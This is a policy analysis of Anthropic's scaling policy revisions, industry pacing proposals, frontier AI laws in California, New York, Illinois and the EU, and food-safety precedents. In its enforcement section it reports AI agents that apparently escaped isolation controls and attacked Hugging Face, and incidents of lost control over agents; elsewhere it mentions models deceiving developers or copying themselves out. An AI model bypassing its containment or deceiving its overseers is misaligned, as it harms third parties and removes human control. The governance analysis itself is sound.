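Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Once models reached higher levels of ability, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing them, but that security is now an "industry-wide recommendation".

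An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) covers three situations in which competitors' behaviour changes what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
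| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To be at least as careful as those competitors | Yes |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the case that worries it most, in which a careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and its competitors would not all be careful. Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the policy's starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if rivals did not match them, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals are careful or far behind.

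In return, Anthropic must publish more. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, in which it assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. If the explanation relies heavily on risks that other companies are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must both approve it. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

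Revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause even when none of the three situations applied, and gave the Trust power to demand outside reviews. In July, it stopped promising to show the full Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now see it, and the others get a version with a few redactions.

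### Three firms and four rules

Competitor clauses can lower or raise safeguards, depending on their wording. Suppose three firms, A, B and C, have equally capable models and plan safeguards at levels 5, 4 and 2, where 5 is the strictest.

*Illustration: where the three firms end up if each goes as low as its rule allows*

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor clause | 5 | 4 | 2 |
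| Each may drop to the weakest rival's level | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each may drop, but must stay one level above the weakest rival | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Each must match the best rival if the cost is similar, and it is | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the dropping rule, C sets the level for everyone without negotiating or even adopting the rule. The result is Underdal's lowest common denominator, reached without a treaty or a veto. A floor like OpenAI's keeps A and B one level higher than they would otherwise be.

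A matching rule requires more cooperation than a dropping rule. If C never adopts the matching rule, the result is 5, 5 and 2, because A and B cannot commit C to anything. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards likewise binds only Anthropic. A matching rule therefore raises safeguards only at the companies that accept it, while one careless company can lower them at every rival that uses a dropping rule.

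Matching also depends on cost. Filters that block questions about biological weapons are fairly cheap to copy once someone has shown how to build them. Protection from a foreign intelligence service may require years of work, so a company could fairly say that the cost was not similar. If C could afford level 4 but not level 5, the firms would end at 5, 5 and 4. Matching is therefore likely to spread cheap safeguards but not expensive ones.

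Companies also need to know what their rivals are doing. Many disclose little about their security, and Anthropic promises to match only safeguards for which it has strong evidence. It admits that it will often lack enough information and have to rely on judgement. A company in that position can decide that its rivals are careless when it wants to weaken its own safeguards, or that the evidence is too thin when it would otherwise have to strengthen them.

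Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks recruitment can push companies to raise their safety standards without any clause in their frameworks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few had done this, those companies usually became much more interested in the practice. This could well work for practices that job candidates hear about, but it gives a company less reason to improve security measures it keeps secret.

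### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it weakened its promise.

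Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, doubted that a pause would work as a warning. He thought governments might see it as a false alarm, because the evidence on biological risk was still inconclusive, and that companies slightly behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity.

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. Some of its higher thresholds seemed to require security against state-backed attackers, which he thought would take a pause of perhaps years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have badly damaged the company, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

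This is a serious problem with any rule that a company enforces on itself. If the evidence is ambiguous, declaring that a model has crossed a threshold costs the company months of sales, while waiting for another test costs it very little. Rather than remove the pause, Anthropic could have let an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold, although it would still have faced rivals who did not stop.

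Karnofsky thought that ambitious but achievable goals would motivate staff better than impossible ones, and this has some early support. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal was much easier than stopping a state from stealing a model.

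### The case against

Many people had believed that Anthropic would pause regardless of what its rivals did. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression, though he says the policy always allowed for revision. Williams and Freund say some people have since lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments. A company can win the same praise for a promise with an exception in a footnote as for an unconditional one, and the difference matters only when the promise becomes hard to keep.

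Williams and Freund also think that if Anthropic had stopped work at great cost, governments might have taken it as a signal to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway.

They were also concerned that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. Karnofsky hoped others would adopt similar policies. He did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a document like this, so he saw little harm in companies saying they wouldn't. But if he was wrong about even one of them, saying so could remove a safeguard that would have worked.

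Williams and Freund, in an analysis published with the AI governance research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3 but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing very capable models. They added that if the real problem was collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They concluded that the effect of version 3 would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how its rivals reacted.

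### When Anthropic reached its threshold

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to one of its most important thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for progress to run at twice the rate expected without much help from AI, with further acceleration likely. If more computing power and better methods would normally multiply a model's effective scale by nine in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one and multiply it by about 81.

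Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, in a filing for its share sale. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

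Under version 2, a similar declaration would probably have forced Anthropic to slow down, pause or invoke its competitor clause. Anthropic told investors about the threshold, which gives some support to Karnofsky's argument that companies will be more candid when candour does them less harm. But it may still have been slow to make the declaration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

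METR judged the substance of Anthropic's reasoning, while the yearly review covers procedure. Readers cannot judge that reasoning themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Competition therefore limited what the public could learn from the reports that were meant to make up for the lost pause.

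Anthropic did slow down in some ways. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay. Nothing in version 3.4 clearly required either step, so Anthropic could reverse them without breaking a commitment.

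### Did rivals loosen or tighten?

OpenAI became more cautious in practice during 2026, but its written rules became less certain. In August, it slowed work on Astra while rewriting the framework that was supposed to govern that decision. Accounts also differ on who was left to apply the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

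Little of this looks like a response to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI had its own reasons to act, including Astra's hacking abilities and its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The danger that Williams and Freund foresaw may still appear when OpenAI finishes its new framework, particularly if the framework gives the company more freedom to follow rivals with weaker commitments.

### Slowing down together

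If slowing down alone would put a company too far behind its rivals, companies could slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The limits on progress need government help, partly because competitors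 that agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. But a lab can easily endorse a slower pace when nobody has specified how much slower.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill in Congress. Until a law passes, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. As in version 3 of its policy, the company is doing less alone than it recommends for everyone. Anthropic had also gone public earlier that month, which gave it shareholders to satisfy.

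*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these waits would gain, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

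These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies keep the waits in place throughout. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in training gains only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is slightly too low. By these estimates, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the training delay, even though the training delay sounds like the bigger sacrifice.

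Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks the plan is far too modest. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies use it well. Lifland expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Their disagreement depends heavily on how long the safety research will take, which nobody knows.

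Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14 days. He compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the plan. Amodei says that a leading company can pull others more strongly toward better practices, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race for more powerful AI as well as safer AI, and that even its best safety practices are badly inadequate. In the illustration, three firms that all reach level 5 are not safe if their models require level 8.

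In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, and also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. Around the end of November, OpenAI went further, proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI gave much the same reason as Anthropic, which is that a company holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, and that this had put it at some competitive disadvantage.

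The proposal does not specify the first limit or the test a developer would have to pass to exceed it. If every leading company has to agree on those terms, the most reluctant one can hold out for a high limit and an easy test.

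## What did lawmakers take from the AI companies' frameworks?

OpenAI's proposed limits would bind only the companies that agree to them, but a legislature can also bind those that refuse. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has published a code of practice. All four make the safety framework their central requirement. California's legislators openly took the idea from the companies. The text of their law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some reported too little to protect the public.

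The three state laws allow fines for a company that breaks its own framework, but none limits how dangerous a model may be.

### Four sets of rules

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
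| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | 10²⁵ or more, or any the EU's AI Office designates |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Companies that sign the Code |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | Independent evaluators for new models, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
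| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's fines come from its AI Act. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the act, and a company that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while the maximum in California would be $1 million per violation.

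Much of SB 53 requires what companies were already doing. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security and updates, which METR had found in most of the twelve published policies. The law also requires a report with each new model, but a developer can use the model card it would probably have published anyway. Some of the report's required contents are easy to provide, such as the release date and the languages the model supports.

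Other parts of the law go beyond company practice. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. These rules depend less on how strict a company is willing to make its own promises.

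The EU Code is stricter than SB 53 about the safeguards themselves. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, explain that SB 53 lets a developer choose its security practices as long as it describes and follows them. The Code requires developers to protect at least against non-state outsiders and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. It also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release.

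The state laws left out the most important promise in the first scaling policies, which was to stop under stated conditions. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, but not to name any condition under which it would stop. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition sets a numerical threshold for the harm, which most companies had not done, but not for its probability.

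### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed duties on developers, auditors and the companies that supplied computing power, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The industry objected strongly, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

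Newsom then commissioned a report from outside experts, published in June 2025. It emphasised transparency and proposed third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections. SB 53, Wiener's next bill, adopted key elements of the report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

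Legislators added a third-party audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. CSIS sees the removal as a sign that such requirements are fragile when the industry opposes them. The expert report was not enough to keep the requirement in the bill, although its recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers survived.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it on September 29. That summer, it had published its own proposal for a transparency law covering the largest developers. According to CSIS, both the proposal and the law require a published framework, risk assessments and safeguards, but only the law covers the security of the model itself. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to count a developer as compliant if it signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, but SB 53 lets developers substitute federal rules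 only for its incident reporting, and only if those rules are at least as strict. An Illinois bill later contained a provision much like the one OpenAI wanted.

CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed and that "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law." But it does not think the companies simply wrote the rules. The same experts, advocacy groups and companies took part in several of these processes. For example, the researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU Code's working group on reducing technical risks, and a co-author of the California report was a vice chair of the Code's transparency group.

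### New York's lost audit

New York's legislature passed a stricter law than California's in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the changes.

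| | Original RAISE Act | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None specific to AI |
| Test for a large developer | Spending on training | Over $500 million in revenue |
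| Regulator | Homeland security division | New office in the financial regulator, with power to write rules |

Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. It was fair to criticize the release ban as "without adequate specificity," since nobody had settled what made a risk unreasonable. But that criticism does not explain well why the audit was removed, since an audit could have checked whether a company followed its own framework.

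The new test for a large developer also leaves a gap. A start-up with no revenue that spent $1 billion on training would have been a large developer under the original law, but it needs no framework under the amended law or California's.

Rulemaking may eventually make up for some of these losses in New York, if the new office uses its power to write rules. The state's financial regulator can consider additional reporting and publication requirements without waiting for the legislature, while California's law gives its agency no similar power.

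### Illinois brings the audit back

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit bill. ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that Anthropic's head of state and local government relations said the bill formalised several things leading companies already did voluntarily. Anthropic's policy already provided for outside reviews, so the audit requirement would require less change from Anthropic than from a company without such reviews. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the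 rest of the technology lobby fought hard against the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains several protections that UL 4600 lacks. The auditor cannot work for the developer or have a financial interest in it, and the developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit.

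The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough. If a company promised to test for biological risks once a year, an auditor could confirm that it had done so, but would not have to decide whether yearly tests were enough.

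The developer then publishes the report with redactions, and even the state receives a redacted copy. The developer can also stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. Some of these restrictions are sensible, because details of a model's security could help someone steal it. But the state will find it hard to tell whether a company has redacted something because it reveals a danger to the public or because it is embarrassing.

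### Can a company write itself a weak framework?

SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each topic, but sets no minimum standard for that approach. Suppose company A promises to test its models every month and withhold any dangerous model until outside experts have tried and failed to break its safeguards. Company B promises to test "periodically" and have senior staff review the results. Both have described their approach, as the law requires. But if A tests a week late, the state could seek a fine of up to $1 million, while B could wait most of a year between tests without clearly breaking its promise.

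The law therefore makes strict promises riskier than weak ones, which gives A a reason to write more like B.

Under SB 53, a company can also change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could weaken a safeguard on March 1, release a model on March 2 and publish nothing about the change until March 31. The state might argue that the company had violated the older framework still on its website, or that leaving it there was misleading. But the law does not clearly require a company to publish a change before acting on it.

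The objection is therefore largely right, although SB 53 makes weakening a framework more awkward. xAI dropped thresholds from its draft framework without apparent explanation. A large developer that removed thresholds from a framework in force under SB 53 would have to publish a justification, which journalists and rivals could challenge. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates industry standards, so a company that ignores a good standard may have to say so.

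Supporters of transparency can reply that legislators don't yet know what to require. Even Anthropic could not tell when its models had crossed its biological weapons threshold, so a legislature might well choose a bad test. With frameworks and incident reports from several companies, legislators could compare the companies' methods and require the better ones later. SB 53's findings mention the aim of gathering evidence and acknowledge that more legislation may be needed for smaller developers.

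I would find this argument more persuasive if more of the evidence were public.

The incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines the incident details. Only a few companies build these models, so a report that hides their identities may contain very little.

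### One policy for the public and one for the law

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their voluntary safety policies separate from the frameworks the law covers, because it fines a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Missing a goal in a voluntary policy does not automatically break the law, so companies may set harder goals there than they would if they could be fined for missing them. But the strongest promises may then end up in the document that is harder to enforce, and readers have to compare the two documents to find out which promises are binding.

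Separating its voluntary policy from its legal framework does not fully protect a company. Suppose a company promises in its voluntary policy to test every six months, but commits in its legal framework only to testing regularly. If it tests after eight months, it has probably broken only the voluntary promise. If it then claims to have tested on time, it may have made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits wherever the statement appears. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

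A prosecutor could also argue that a company's voluntary scaling policy is part of the framework that SB 53 requires. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and a scaling policy fits that description whatever its title. The company would reply that it had published another document to meet the requirement.

### Which models count?

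In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If he counted operations in the same way as the law, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell outside the main provisions of SB 53.

The law counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Suppose a company uses 7×10²⁵ operations to train a model and 2×10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9×10²⁵, so the law does not cover the model. If an upgrade takes another 2×10²⁵, the total rises to 1.1×10²⁶ and the law covers the upgraded model. A new model that used 9×10²⁵ operations would not be covered, even if it were far more capable.

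Companies can train one model on another's output, a technique called distillation. SB 53 does not expressly count the computing used to train the first model toward the second model's total. A company could therefore train a large model for internal use and distill it into a smaller one that might stay below the law's computing threshold. New York's original law covered some distilled models, but the amendments removed that provision.

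The law covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. The developer's framework has to apply only to models above the threshold, and only for those models must it publish a report with each release and report serious incidents. The law encourages incident reports for smaller models but doesn't require them. The whistleblower rules protect safety staff who report dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the threshold.

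The threshold will also cover less as training methods improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in one year would need only about 1.1×10²⁵ two years later, which would still be above the EU's threshold. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as of May 2026. These are outside estimates, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high.

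Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendations. A simple change would be to apply the rules to all of a covered developer's general-purpose models, perhaps with an exception for minor ones. The developer would then gain less by keeping a model just under the limit.

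### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace much of this. The White House has urged it to override state AI laws, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating only a voluntary system for giving the government access to models before release. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it in turn overrides new local rules on the same subject within California.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

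Any power to block a model would go beyond the three state laws. But the government might rarely be able to use this one, because a court would want proof that the danger was both catastrophic and imminent. A model that substantially helped weapon makers might not meet that test until someone was close to using a weapon.

Licensing evaluators matters less if the law keeps them independent in other ways. Illinois does not license its auditors either, but it sets rules on their competence and finances. Without such rules, a developer could choose the most lenient evaluator.

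The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A broad override could remove Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place, while a narrower one could replace only duplicate reporting rules. Illinois accepts federal incident reporting in place of its own only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

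### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under the law, so the group could not take the case to court itself.

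California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law are both much older than SB 53, and neither was written for AI. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

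SB 53's categories of serious incident may fit the attack on Hugging Face poorly. Most require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none has been reported there. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did bypass controls meant to isolate them from the internet, but the company could dispute whether they deceived it or whether the risk was high enough. Because incident reports are confidential, the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

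The older laws also offer stronger remedies in some respects. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so with two defendants the state would need 200 violations to match SB 53's $1 million maximum for one. But Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost it far more.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. If Bonta wins on the deception claim, a company's published promises could become enforceable in California even when they are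 not part of its legal framework.

A group of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of hiding the dangers of ChatGPT from users, according to Action News Jax.

CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it needs no new AI law to act if it finds that a company misled consumers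 about safety.

Deception cases are easiest to bring against companies that made specific promises, so a developer that published nothing would give prosecutors less to quote. SB 53 partly corrects this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

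## What made company safety norms strict or weak in other industries?

AI developers' frameworks are too new for anyone to measure how much harm they have prevented, but four older norms have longer records. Two began with a single firm, as Anthropic's policy did: Pillsbury developed HACCP, a way of preventing food poisoning, for NASA, and J.P. Morgan published value-at-risk, a measure of trading losses. Industry groups created the other two, Responsible Care in chemicals and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after disasters. These two offer little evidence about how one company's rule spreads, but they show what can happen once many firms have accepted a norm and somebody has to enforce it. Responsible Care had almost no enforcement for years, while INPO had a good deal.

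### Food: from astronauts to chicken

Pillsbury joined the American space food programme in 1959. According to *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009), NASA set strict limits on bacteria, and the company found that it had to test so much of each batch that little was left to eat. Mobileye's researchers later ran into a similar problem with test mileage. Pillsbury solved its problem by controlling the process instead of relying on tests of the product. It borrowed the idea from NASA, which already required its engineers to identify critical control points. Even this single-firm norm therefore owed a lot to a demanding government customer.

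HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) now has seven principles, which a maker of canned soup might apply as follows.

| Principle | Canned soup |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Spores that cause botulism can survive in a sealed can |
| Find the critical control points | Heating the sealed can |
| Set critical limits | The coldest part of the can must reach 121°C for three minutes |
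| Monitor | Record the time and temperature of every batch |
| Correct failures | Reheat or destroy a batch that falls short |
| Verify | Check the thermometers and review the records |
| Document | Keep the records for inspectors |

Pillsbury presented the method at a national conference in 1971, but other companies were slow to adopt it. Fatal botulism from canned soup that summer changed the canners' minds, and their trade association petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulations, as NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* recounts. The FDA then asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors, who spent 11 days in the classroom and 10 evaluating canning plants, and published rules for canned food in 1973. Having a food company train the government's food inspectors could have gone badly, but canning has a step that reliably kills the bacteria, and an inspector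 can look up whether a batch got hot enough.

The meat industry resisted for another twenty years. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box killed four children and made more than 700 people ill, according to *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*. Meat and poultry companies then lobbied for regulation to win back their customers. A federal rule (Federal Register, 1996) required every meat and poultry plant to have a HACCP system and written sanitation procedures. Slaughterhouses also had to test for bacteria that indicate faecal contamination, and the government set limits on *Salmonella*. International food standards adopted HACCP in the same decade, which gave it force in trade between countries.

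The *Salmonella* limits were lenient in practice, though easy to fail in principle. The regulator, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), based them on what the industry already achieved. About 20% of chicken carcasses carried the bacteria before the rule, so the limit allowed 12 contaminated carcasses in a set of 51. FSIS's *HACCP Implementation* explains that an average plant would pass the test 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a plant that contaminated 30% of its chickens would still pass about one time in five. For ground turkey, the limit was 29 contaminated samples out of 53.

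*Samples that tested positive for* Salmonella *in large plants*

| Product | Before the rule | First year of testing (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken carcasses | 20% | 10.9% |
| Pig carcasses | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| Ground turkey | 49.9% | 36.4% |

The regulator doubted that HACCP deserved all the credit for these falls. Evidence on illness is more mixed. Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, then at the same regulator, estimated that the rule prevented about 190,000 chicken-related illnesses a year, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012). Nearly all of the improvement had come by 2000.

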